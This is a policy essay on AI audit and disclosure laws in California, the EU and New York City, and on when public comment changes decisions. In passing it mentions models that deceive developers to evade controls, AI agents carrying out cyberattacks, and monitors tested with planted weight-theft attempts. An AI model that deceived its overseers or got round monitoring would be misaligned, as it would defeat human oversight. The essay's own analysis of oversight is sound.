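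Finally, the developer has to face a penalty for a bad result. The penalties in Gujarat came from a regulator, and those in Bangladesh from buyers and a binding contract. The White House Accord has no penalties, and a legal duty to publish may achieve little without enforcement, as low compliance with New York City's law on audits of hiring software suggests. The form of the penalty also matters. If a developer lost everything by just missing a pass mark, its auditor would be under the same pressure to be lenient as a restaurant inspector deciding whether to record one more violation. A penalty that grew with the size of the failure would reduce that pressure and give the worst performers the strongest reason to improve, as happened at the dirtiest plants in Gujarat.

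## What audit disclosure do AI laws require?

Most AI laws make developers disclose their own safety work and leave outside audits optional. The laws that do require an audit mostly cover systems other than frontier models, such as social media platforms or hiring software. They differ on whether the regulator automatically gets the full version of a document when the public gets a redacted one.

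### California's transparency law

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, does not require an audit. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, its main publishing duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. According to DLA Piper (2025), the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so, but it cannot omit the subject.

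California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally due within 15 days, and regular summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not receive these documents, and they are exempt from public records requests, according to a digest by the California Legislature.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the threshold for reporting an incident is high. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer could argue that such an event falls outside that category. Another category might apply, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

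Developers may redact their own published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state. The law firm ZwillGen warns that excessive redaction may undercut the disclosures, but an official who sees only the public version would struggle to tell whether a redaction was excessive.

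SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This could in principle apply to a developer that advertised a monitor's 80 per cent detection rate while hiding how much activity the monitor never read, but someone would first have to discover the hidden figure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. So far, the law has done more to support disclosure than verification.

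### Rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The article quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework".

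AB 1405 regulates the "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct one. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an audit of whether a developer had done so would probably count. A review like METR's, which examined whether Anthropic was right to call its risk low, might not count because it tests an argument about danger rather than compliance with a statute.

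The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what the auditor's report must contain:

- the scope and objectives;
- the results, with the documents needed to support them;
- remedies for each fault, where appropriate;
- whether the company followed its own safety standards within the audit's scope;
- the limitations, including subjects the auditor did not assess and material gaps in evidence or access;
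- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

This is close to the minimum contents that researchers have proposed for public reports, except that it leaves out fees and the company's objections. But AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the company it audited. It doesn't require anyone to publish the report or file it with the state. The section on gaps in access therefore has to reach only the company, which already knows what the auditor did not see. The law doesn't forbid publication, so whether the report can be published depends on the contract.

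Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If the state investigates an auditor for misconduct, it can obtain the information it reasonably needs, which could include those files. A court might also order their release in a lawsuit. Both routes are slow and start only after somebody suspects a problem, and both depend on the auditor having kept the files.

The public register will show each auditor's name, contact details, qualifications, services and working methods, and the laws it audits against. Auditors may redact trade secrets from the description of their methods. The register won't list audits, so the public can't use it to learn that a developer started one and then withdrew. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the state's website, but outsiders who have never seen an audit report will rarely know of any. The auditor's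 own staff are probably best placed to report it, and AB 1405 forbids the auditor to stop or punish them for doing so.

The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed or operated for the company. If an auditor hired under the White House Accord ran part of a company's monitoring, it could not assess that monitoring in a covered audit in California. The auditor also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the audited work at the company. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards on reporting and independence instead.

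#### The voluntary tier

The second law, SB 813, lets an auditor apply for designation as an "independent verification organization", by which the state recognises its expertise in assessing AI risks. The designation accredits the auditor, not the developer. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. The organisation may charge the developer it assesses market-rate fees, as long as payment does not depend on the results. The polluting plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors, and a ban on explicitly tying fees to results would still have allowed them to do so.

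Each designated organisation must report yearly to the state and the Legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report must summarise the organisation's standards and methods and disclose relevant changes in its governance or funding. It does not have to include the organisation's findings about any developer. The organisation may redact the report on much the same grounds as developers can under SB 53. Like developers, it must describe and justify the redactions in any published version and keep the full text for five years.

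A developer might still volunteer for an audit because it could help in a lawsuit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it finds the exact meaning unclear. The firm also advises investors to ask companies whether they have had an audit, what it found and how they fixed the faults. Investors with enough money at stake could get answers that the public has no right to.

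### The governor's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the criteria for designated organisations by May 1, 2027, eight months early, and the auditor register by December 1, 2027, 13 months early. The law-firm summary gives both dates for the register, but the order sets December 1. The order does not change when registration becomes compulsory, so auditors will be able to work without registering for the register's first 13 months.

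The order also asked for recommendations by November 16 on whether the state should place verification organisations inside developers' labs and have them check the documents that SB 53 requires. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year. The Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted report, according to a summary by the California Legislature.

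*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* delivered the recommendations on time. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced that companies would have to undergo independent testing against state standards throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed auditors would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Unredacted reporting would fill the largest gap in the present laws, because officials could act on a finding even if its details were too dangerous to publish.

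According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also suggests cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and having officials consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. State assignment, the part of the plan closest to what worked in Gujarat, would relieve some of that pressure because a developer could no longer punish an auditor by hiring another one.

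The plan would also put the burden of proof on developers, which Wiblin counts among its strengths in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Companies would have to show that they comply, and if they could not, a court could bar further development until they did. If a company refused to give an auditor a set of logs, the auditor would not need to prove that the logs contained anything bad.

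None of this is law. The Legislature returns on December 7, and an ordinary bill passed next year would not take effect until January 2028. Lawmakers could act sooner with a two-thirds majority or in a special session. Wiblin warns that companies could challenge such a law in court, and lists free speech among the most likely grounds. That risk is real for rules about publication, since in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A duty to give findings to a regulator confidentially may be easier to defend than a duty to publish them, though the court did not settle that question.

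The state may meanwhile obtain evidence through a lawsuit. Its Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by the company's agents, and a court can order the parties to hand over documents that an auditor in a voluntary audit could only request.

### Other states and Congress

Some other states would require outside checks. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026) reports that the Illinois measure requires an annual third-party assessment of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. This would catch a developer that ignored its framework, but one with an undemanding framework could pass easily. A Massachusetts Senate bill would go further and require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed the bill, while OpenAI supported a narrower version. Both companies had endorsed California's two laws on auditors,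 which let them decline an audit.

Congress has not required audits of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill with provisions on audits and disclosure, has not become law. Developers' only federal commitments are the voluntary ones in the White House Accord. Congress could override the states' rules with weaker ones, but Wiblin thinks this is unlikely before the new Congress meets and would be difficult afterwards.

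### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act gives regulators much more information than SB 53 does, but requires little public disclosure about individual tests. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must publish a summary of the content used for training. For models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, providers must also test the model adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

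The Act does not require an outside audit of these models. But if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how providers can meet the Act's requirements. Providers can sign it to help show that they comply, or show this another way. For models with systemic risk, a signatory gives the AI Office two main documents: a framework describing how the company manages the risks, and a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office receives both documents without redactions, unless national security law requires some.

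The model report includes test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. The samples let an official check whether the questions were sensible and the grading was fair, which a score does not show. However, five samples are far too few to check an error rate. If a grader misjudged one answer in ten, five random samples would include no misjudged answers about 59 per cent of the time.

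The Code also expects signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the signatory searched early and could not find suitable evaluators. Evaluators should get adequate access, information and time. Any report they write goes to the AI Office with the model report, as far as confidentiality duties allow and in a way that lets the evaluators control publication of their findings. A contract with strict confidentiality terms could therefore keep an evaluator's report from the regulator.

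The publication requirement is the weakest part. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as" necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. So the company decides, at least at first, whether publication is necessary and what to remove. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report and object, but outside researchers can't.

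### Audits of large platforms

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, does require outside audits and their publication. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties such as assessing and reducing the risks from their recommendation systems. The companies must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer questions. An auditor who is refused access can point to a breach of the law, which METR could not do when OpenAI initially supplied partial transcripts.

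The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If it could not examine something, it must explain why. With either of the last two opinions, it must also recommend specific measures, and the platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If the platform rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe what it did instead. This rule is worth copying because most proposals for AI audit reports neglect how the problems found will be fixed.

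Regulators receive the audit report and the repair report when they are finished. The platform publishes both, along with its own risk assessment, within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and anything that would endanger security or harm users. If it does, it must send regulators the full versions and its reasons for the removals.

California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the public that they redacted something and roughly why, but it does not automatically give the regulator the redacted text. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give the regulator that text and their reasons for removing it, but does not expressly require them to mark redactions in the public version. A law could easily require both public notice and regulator access, since developers and platforms already have to write down their reasons.

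The Act also restricts auditors' ties to the platforms they audit. They may not sell related non-audit services to a platform in the 12 months before or after auditing it, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor. Three months is also a long time for an AI model, although it suits a yearly audit of a platform's procedures.

### New York City's law on hiring software

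New York City made publication compulsory for a much larger and less closely watched group of companies. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates.

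The auditor works mainly from hiring or test data and compares how often the tool favours different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no pass mark. It also doesn't require the employer to send the audit to the city, so regulators normally see the same information as the public.

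Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested the law in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports, posted by under 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

The study could not establish that this apparent mass noncompliance broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as several other factors can decide that the law doesn't apply, and need not tell anyone. Other employers may not use such a tool at all.

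If 10 per cent of the 391 employers, or about 39, used a tool that the law covered, the 18 reports would mean that 46 per cent of them had complied. If half of the employers used one, only 9 per cent had complied. Nobody outside the companies knew which figure was closer, because an employer with no report might have broken the law, used a tool the law did not cover, or used no tool at all. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

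Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool, or change how much weight it gave the score and decide that it no longer had to publish. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city department responsible for the law. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75 per cent of their calls about such tools went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential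 cases. The auditors called these cases potential because a website alone cannot show how an employer uses a score.

The city could have made missing reports informative by requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a signed attestation that it used no covered tool. Posting neither would then have been a breach, and a false attestation would have given officials a specific claim to investigate. SB 53 already has a somewhat similar rule, which requires developers to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

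### The laws compared

The table covers the ordinary duties under each law and leaves out what a court or a special investigation might obtain.

| Law | Is an audit required? | What the auditor receives | What the regulator receives | What is public | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No right of access | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | Developer, with a description and reasons |
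| California AB 1405 | No, but covered audits need a registered auditor from 2029 | Whatever the company agrees to | Auditor's registration details, not the audit report | Register of auditors | Auditor, for trade secrets in its description of methods |
| California SB 813 | No | Whatever the company agrees to | Yearly report on the auditor's methods, governance and funding | Criteria for designation | Auditor, with a description and reasons |
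| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No under the Act; the Code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | Adequate access, information and time under the Code | Technical documents on request; under the Code, full frameworks and model reports | Summary of training content; under the Code, safety summaries where necessary | Provider, in the published summaries |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, yearly for the largest platforms | All relevant data and premises | Full audit and repair reports, with reasons for any removals | Audit, repair and risk reports within three months | Platform |
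| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, within a year before using a covered tool | Data for calculating bias | Nothing automatically | Summary of results | No specific rule; the employer posts only a summary |

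## When does public comment influence a decision?

The AI audit laws in the comparison at most give the public documents to read. None requires a developer to invite comments on an audit or to answer the ones it receives. Since 1946, American federal agencies have generally had to do both when they write regulations. Courts have since ruled on what commenters are entitled to see, and researchers have measured how often comments change anything.

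### Notice and comment, step by step

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency first publishes a notice containing the terms of its proposed rule, or at least a description of the subjects and issues. It then lets anyone send in written data, views or arguments. After considering them, it issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. In practice these statements can run to hundreds of pages, because courts expect agencies to explain their reasoning and answer the important comments.

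People affected by a rule can challenge it in court after an agency issues it. Judges review the record the agency had when it decided, and can set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence. The threat of a lawsuit gives officials a strong reason to read public comments.

Officials do most of the work on a rule before they invite public comment. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (2024) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes two to three years to develop most major rules, during which a working group from several of its offices examines the evidence. The public then often has 30 or 60 days to respond. Officials can still correct a number or add an exception then, but they are much less likely to abandon an approach they have spent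 years building.

### The right to see the data

In August 1971 the EPA proposed a limit on the dust from new cement plants. The final rule, issued that December, allowed 0.30 pounds of dust for each ton of material fed into the kiln. The EPA relied partly on tests at a plant in Pennsylvania, but during the comment period manufacturers could read only a brief summary of the results. They received the details in April 1972, four months after the rule became final.

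One manufacturer gave the details to Ralph Striker, an engineer who designed pollution controls for cement plants. The EPA had reported emissions of 0.202 pounds per ton in the first test, well within the limit. Striker concluded that the sampling was faulty and that the true figure was about 0.404, well above the limit. A court sent the matter back to the EPA for a response, but the EPA added Striker's analysis to the file without writing a reply.

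In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the case back again. It held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. Agencies should generally disclose the basis of a proposal when they publish it or, if a deadline makes that impossible, as soon as the information is available. The court also limited the duty to reply to comments by requiring a commenter who points out a mistake to show why it might have affected the result. Striker had done so, though the court did not decide whether he was right.

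#### The redacted radio studies

Three decades later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) disclosed only part of its evidence. It was writing a rule to allow internet service over electric power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio. The American Radio Relay League, which represents amateur operators, asked for the FCC's interference studies and received one document. The FCC issued the rule in October 2004, citing its own field tests. That December it released five staff studies but blacked out parts of them, saying these contained preliminary results or staff opinions. On one page it blacked out everything except the heading, "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (high-frequency broadband over power lines).

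In *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC could not rely on a study while hiding the parts that might count against its decision. The judges read the hidden passages in private and found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and conclusions about the methods. The League only had to show that it had something useful to say about these passages, not that they would have changed the rule.

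The court ordered the FCC to release the full studies for comment and to explain its rejection of three British studies, which it had dismissed in a single sentence. But the court rejected the League's other complaints and did not order a different rule, so the League gained only the chance to argue its case again with better information.

Judge David Tatel gave a further reason for disclosure, which is that judges have to weigh the evidence for and against a rule and cannot do so if the agency has removed the evidence against it. Yet he also noted that agencies may exclude a staff study from the record entirely by not relying on it. The doctrine therefore protects better against redactions than against omissions. Courts have sometimes ordered agencies to add internal documents to the record, but a challenger usually has to know or suspect that a document exists before asking for it.

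#### Is the doctrine good law?

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, later a Supreme Court justice, agreed that the FCC had to release the studies, but only because earlier decisions bound him. He wrote that the Act's text requires an agency to give notice of a proposed rule but not to disclose data. The Supreme Court had held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that judges may not add procedures to the ones Congress chose. Kavanaugh thought the disclosure rule did that, though he allowed that it might sometimes be sensible policy.

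The majority answered that it was interpreting a procedure Congress had already required. The Act gives people an opportunity to take part, and they cannot do so properly if the agency conceals what it relied on. Kavanaugh is more persuasive about the Act's wording, and the majority about its purpose. A legislature that wants commenters on AI audits to see the evidence would do well to say so in the statute, so that the right does not depend on which view a court prefers.

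The Administrative Procedure Act binds agencies, not companies. A developer that asks for comments on its safety framework can withhold the test results, ignore every reply and carry on as planned without breaking the Act. The same is true of the six companies that are to write standards together under the White House Accord. Private bodies have to invite comments only if another law requires it, as federal rules do for college accreditors.

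### Taking part without power

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power people had over the result. Arnstein advised the American housing department on citizen participation in the 1960s, when federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods had to involve the residents.

| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
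| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the votes | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Residents negotiate with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise, and officials decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain, often too late for residents to change the plan | Tokenism |
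| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Residents sit on committees that exist to win their support | Non-participation |

Notice and comment is on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, although an agency's duty to give reasons makes it stronger than most of her examples. At a meeting in New Haven, officials presented a grant proposal that residents had not helped to write. To demonstrate that people were taking part in the planning, they asked for a show of hands on questions such as who favoured a health clinic. In surveys elsewhere, poor mothers often ranked playgrounds for small children first. Arnstein pointed out that most of them did not know what else they could have asked for. They might have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

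However, consultation sometimes worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in being better consumers. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, which few other places nearby would do. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit services instead. These residents had no formal power, but they knew something the planners did not, and the plan was still open to change.

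Later critics coined the term "participation washing" for consultations that make a decision look legitimate while giving participants little say in it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) applied it to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warned that companies could describe almost any contact with the public as participation, including the unpaid work people do when they label images to prove they are human.

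Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, made a related complaint about notice and comment in *Re-Inventing Rulemaking* (1992). He compared it to Kabuki, a highly stylised form of Japanese theatre, because he thought the comment period acts out a process that really happens elsewhere, mostly in informal conversations before the agency publishes its proposal. He said officials who want advice ask for it then, and use the formal comments mainly to build a record for the courts. Elliott relied on experience rather than data, so his claim needs checking against research on what happens to comments.

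### Whose comments change rules?

Influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe the rule an agency would have written without the comments. Researchers usually compare the draft with the final rule and check whether it moved in the direction commenters asked for. This method can overstate influence if the agency had already planned the change, and understate it if the agency kept a provision because supporters defended it.

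Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that businesses influenced the final rules and that other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. Officials may favour business, or businesses may more often send what officials can use, such as cost data and specific changes of wording. Both explanations could be true, and either would disappoint people who hoped that open comment would make rulemaking more democratic.

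More recently, Kenny, Libgober and colleagues (2024) analysed over 260,000 comments on the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis and identified more than 6,000 organisations behind them. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and had more success in changing the rules. This seems to be partly because they could afford comments with more legal and technical detail.

Agencies change rules after reading comments, but many of the changes are small. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Elliott's comparison of public comment to theatre is therefore too harsh as a general description, though it fits attempts to change a rule's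 basic approach better than attempts to fix its details.

An agency can also make comments less effective. In the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, the political scientist Rachel Potter describes how officials use their discretion over procedure to protect their plans, for example by writing complicated rules or allowing little time for comment. Maraam Dwidar, who studies lobbying, found that coalitions of different kinds of organisation were able to change rules. If a business and a consumer group want the same thing, officials have less reason to dismiss the request as self-interested.

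#### Mass campaigns

Campaign groups often ask their supporters to send an agency the same letter. The published version of *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, covers 1,049 such campaigns on 22 EPA rules. The agency responded to the vast majority of them, but the letters' requests matched the final rules poorly. Longer comments from organisations matched the changes to the rules better.

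That comparison may be unfair to the campaigns, because the same group often sends both a form letter and a lawyer's analysis, hoping each will help the other. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* therefore compared whole coalitions. Coders looked at what 256 coalitions, some of them single organisations, had asked for and scored the result from −2 (the rule moved firmly the other way) to 2 (the coalition got most of what it wanted).

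Organisations' comments scored zero on average, but those backed by a mass campaign averaged about −0.75. Groups may be more likely to start a campaign when they expect to lose, and the sample contains many controversial rules, so the lower score does not show that campaigns backfire. Overall, Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns directly helped a coalition succeed.

Public comment campaigns may influence decisions indirectly, through Congress. Legislators were more likely to get involved when groups ran campaigns, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. But legislators sided disproportionately with business coalitions, while public-interest coalitions ran 35 of the 46 campaigns in the sample. The groups that did the most to get the public to write were therefore often not the ones that benefited from legislators' attention.

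Agencies have a legal reason to give little weight to the number of comments on each side. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once explained, in reply to several campaigns, that a rough count of comments for and against may show how interested the public is, but that the agency must decide on the facts and the law. Such a count is also a poor measure of public opinion. *Public Pressure*, a companion to Judge-Lord's study, found that most commenters supported the Obama administration's proposals and opposed the Trump administration's, a pattern that reflected the politics of the groups that organised the commenters.

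#### Eighteen million fakes

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021), so perhaps four million were genuine.

The Republic's *NY AG* reports that a broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. Another 7.7 million apparently came from one 19-year-old student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that there were fake comments on both sides and that the investigation found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud. The providers had hired marketing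 firms to collect comments, and those firms made them up.

The FCC repealed the rules that December. There is no good evidence that the fake comments caused the repeal, which the FCC's chairman already favoured. They still did harm by burying genuine comments and making the total unusable as a measure of public opinion. A consultation that responds to arguments is harder to corrupt this way because extra copies of a letter add no new arguments.

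### Feeling heard

Organisations often judge a consultation by asking participants whether they found it fair. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested what such answers mean in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). Students worked on a task for which an experimenter set a goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the goal, others only after hearing that the decision was final, and the rest not at all.

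The students who spoke before the decision judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, too late to influence the outcome, still judged the procedure fairer than those who had not spoken. A feeling of control explained some, but not all, of the benefit of speaking. People apparently also value being heard as a sign of respect.

This was a laboratory task with little at stake, and someone about to lose a job might be harder to satisfy. Even so, it shows that satisfaction with a consultation is not evidence of influence. If a developer held a friendly public meeting about a model it had already decided to release, most attendees might truthfully say they felt heard. Conversely, commenters who win an important change may be unhappy because they didn't get others they wanted.

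### A test for comments on an AI audit

Better questions to ask about a consultation concern the decision itself. Comments on an AI audit have a real chance of influencing a decision if five conditions hold:

1. The decision is still open.
2. Commenters can see the evidence it rests on.
3. The question is one that they can help to answer.
4. Someone has to answer their comments.
5. That person can change the outcome.

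Comments cannot change a decision if the developer has already made it final or if they go only to people with no power over it. Commenters who lack the evidence, a suitable question or a right to an answer might still have some effect, but largely by luck. Striker could find the fault in the EPA's test only after he had the details, and even then the EPA ignored him until a court required it to respond.

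The duty to answer does not have to be burdensome. A developer could group identical letters and reply once to each point, as agencies do. It could also follow the *Portland Cement* rule and reply only to points that might affect the result. The developer should reply before the decision takes effect, because it will sometimes realize while writing a reply that the commenter is right.

#### An invented consultation

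Suppose a developer announces on May 1 that it will release a new model on June 1. On May 18 it publishes a four-page summary of an outside audit. The summary describes the developer's monitoring as "effective overall", but the detection rates and an account of a disagreement with the auditor are blacked out. The developer invites comments until June 17, and its communications team will publish a summary of the main themes in July.

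| Condition | What the developer did | What would have met the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Open decision | Fixed a release date 16 days before comments closed | Closed comments before deciding whether and when to release |
| Evidence | Hid the detection rates and the disagreement | Published the main figures, the gaps in the audit and both sides of the disagreement |
| Suitable question | Asked, "Is our model safe?" | Asked which uses should wait until the monitoring improves |
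| Answer | Promised a summary of themes | Promised a written reply to each important point before release |
| Power | Gave the job to the communications team | Gave it to an executive or board committee able to delay the release |

Three thousand people respond, most of them with the same letter asking for a delay. An engineer asks how much of the model's activity the monitor reads. This is the best question submitted, because without the answer the hidden detection rates would be hard to interpret even if the developer published them. By July, the model has been on sale for a month. The developer reports that "many people raised questions about monitoring", and it can truthfully say that it consulted 3,000 people about the model's safety.

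The test applies to one decision at a time, so comments that cannot influence a release date could still influence a later decision, such as whether to restrict the model or how to monitor the next one. A developer that wants comments for a later decision should say so in the invitation.

Meeting all five conditions would show only that comments could influence the decision. To show that they did, the developer could publish a draft decision before asking for comments, then list each change it made and the comment that prompted it. A developer might put a bad term in the draft so that it could later remove it in response to comments, but an auditor who had seen the earlier internal drafts could detect this.

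### Comments that change nothing visible

Public comments are worth inviting even when the final decision looks the same as the draft, because they may supply facts that matter later. For example, a nurse might describe how staff on her ward use an AI system in ways the auditor didn't test. That may not be a reason to stop this release, but it could help the next auditor plan a better test.

Comments to an agency also create a record for the courts. Wagner, Barnes and Peters note in *Rulemaking in the Shade* that groups use comments to put their data on file in case they sue later. In *Portland Cement*, the D.C. Circuit wrote that challengers must normally keep to points they first made to the agency. Someone who expects officials to reject an argument may therefore still need to make it. Courts don't review a private company's decision to release a model as they review agency decisions.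 But if the model later caused harm, a specific warning in the comments could help prove that the developer had known about the risk.

Officials can also learn early from comments who is likely to sue and which provisions people do not understand, and legislators can learn that an agency may be straying from what they intended. The comment process may also influence a rule before anyone comments, because officials who know they will have to publish their data have a reason to drop a weak study while they are still drafting. A comparison of the draft and final rules would miss this effect.

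These benefits do not excuse misleading people about what their comments can change. An engineer might happily spend an evening helping to improve next year's audit, but she would rightly feel cheated if she had been trying to stop a release that was already certain.

### What to leave to experts

More public power is not always an improvement, though Arnstein wanted people to have more power over programmes meant for their benefit. Whether a monitor caught 40 of 50 planted violations is a question of fact, and public comment cannot change the answer. Publishing many of the test's details could also help an attacker. There is a reasonable case for letting qualified people settle such findings, with a second team to check them.

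Letting auditors also decide how much risk is acceptable is much harder to justify. Suppose an audit finds that a monitor misses 28 of every 100 serious violations. That miss rate may be tolerable if the model drafts advertisements but intolerable if it can change hospital records. Auditors can estimate how much harm the misses would do, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether patients should bear it so that a hospital can save money.

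The two questions overlap, because somebody has to decide what counts as a serious violation before auditors can measure how many a monitor catches. Experts might test the monitor with planted attempts to steal the model's weights, while patients would worry more about altered prescriptions. So the public should have a say in what an audit looks for before it begins. Outsiders should also be free to criticise the technical work wherever publishing it is safe. Striker was an outsider whose criticism deserved an answer because he had done the calculations, regardless of how many people agreed with him.

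Commenters are a poor substitute for the public in setting the acceptable level of risk, because they are self-selected and the best-funded groups write the most. An elected legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, has a better claim to set that level after hearing from them. It could set the level in advance for each broad kind of use and review it every year. Auditors would then report whether a model met the level, and a developer could release a new version without a new consultation every few weeks.

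## What has become of public comments on AI?

Governments and AI developers have asked the public about AI many times since 2023, mostly about broad policy. It is often hard to tell what the replies changed, because many organisers either had no draft to compare with the final text or did not explain why they changed the draft.

### Three governments

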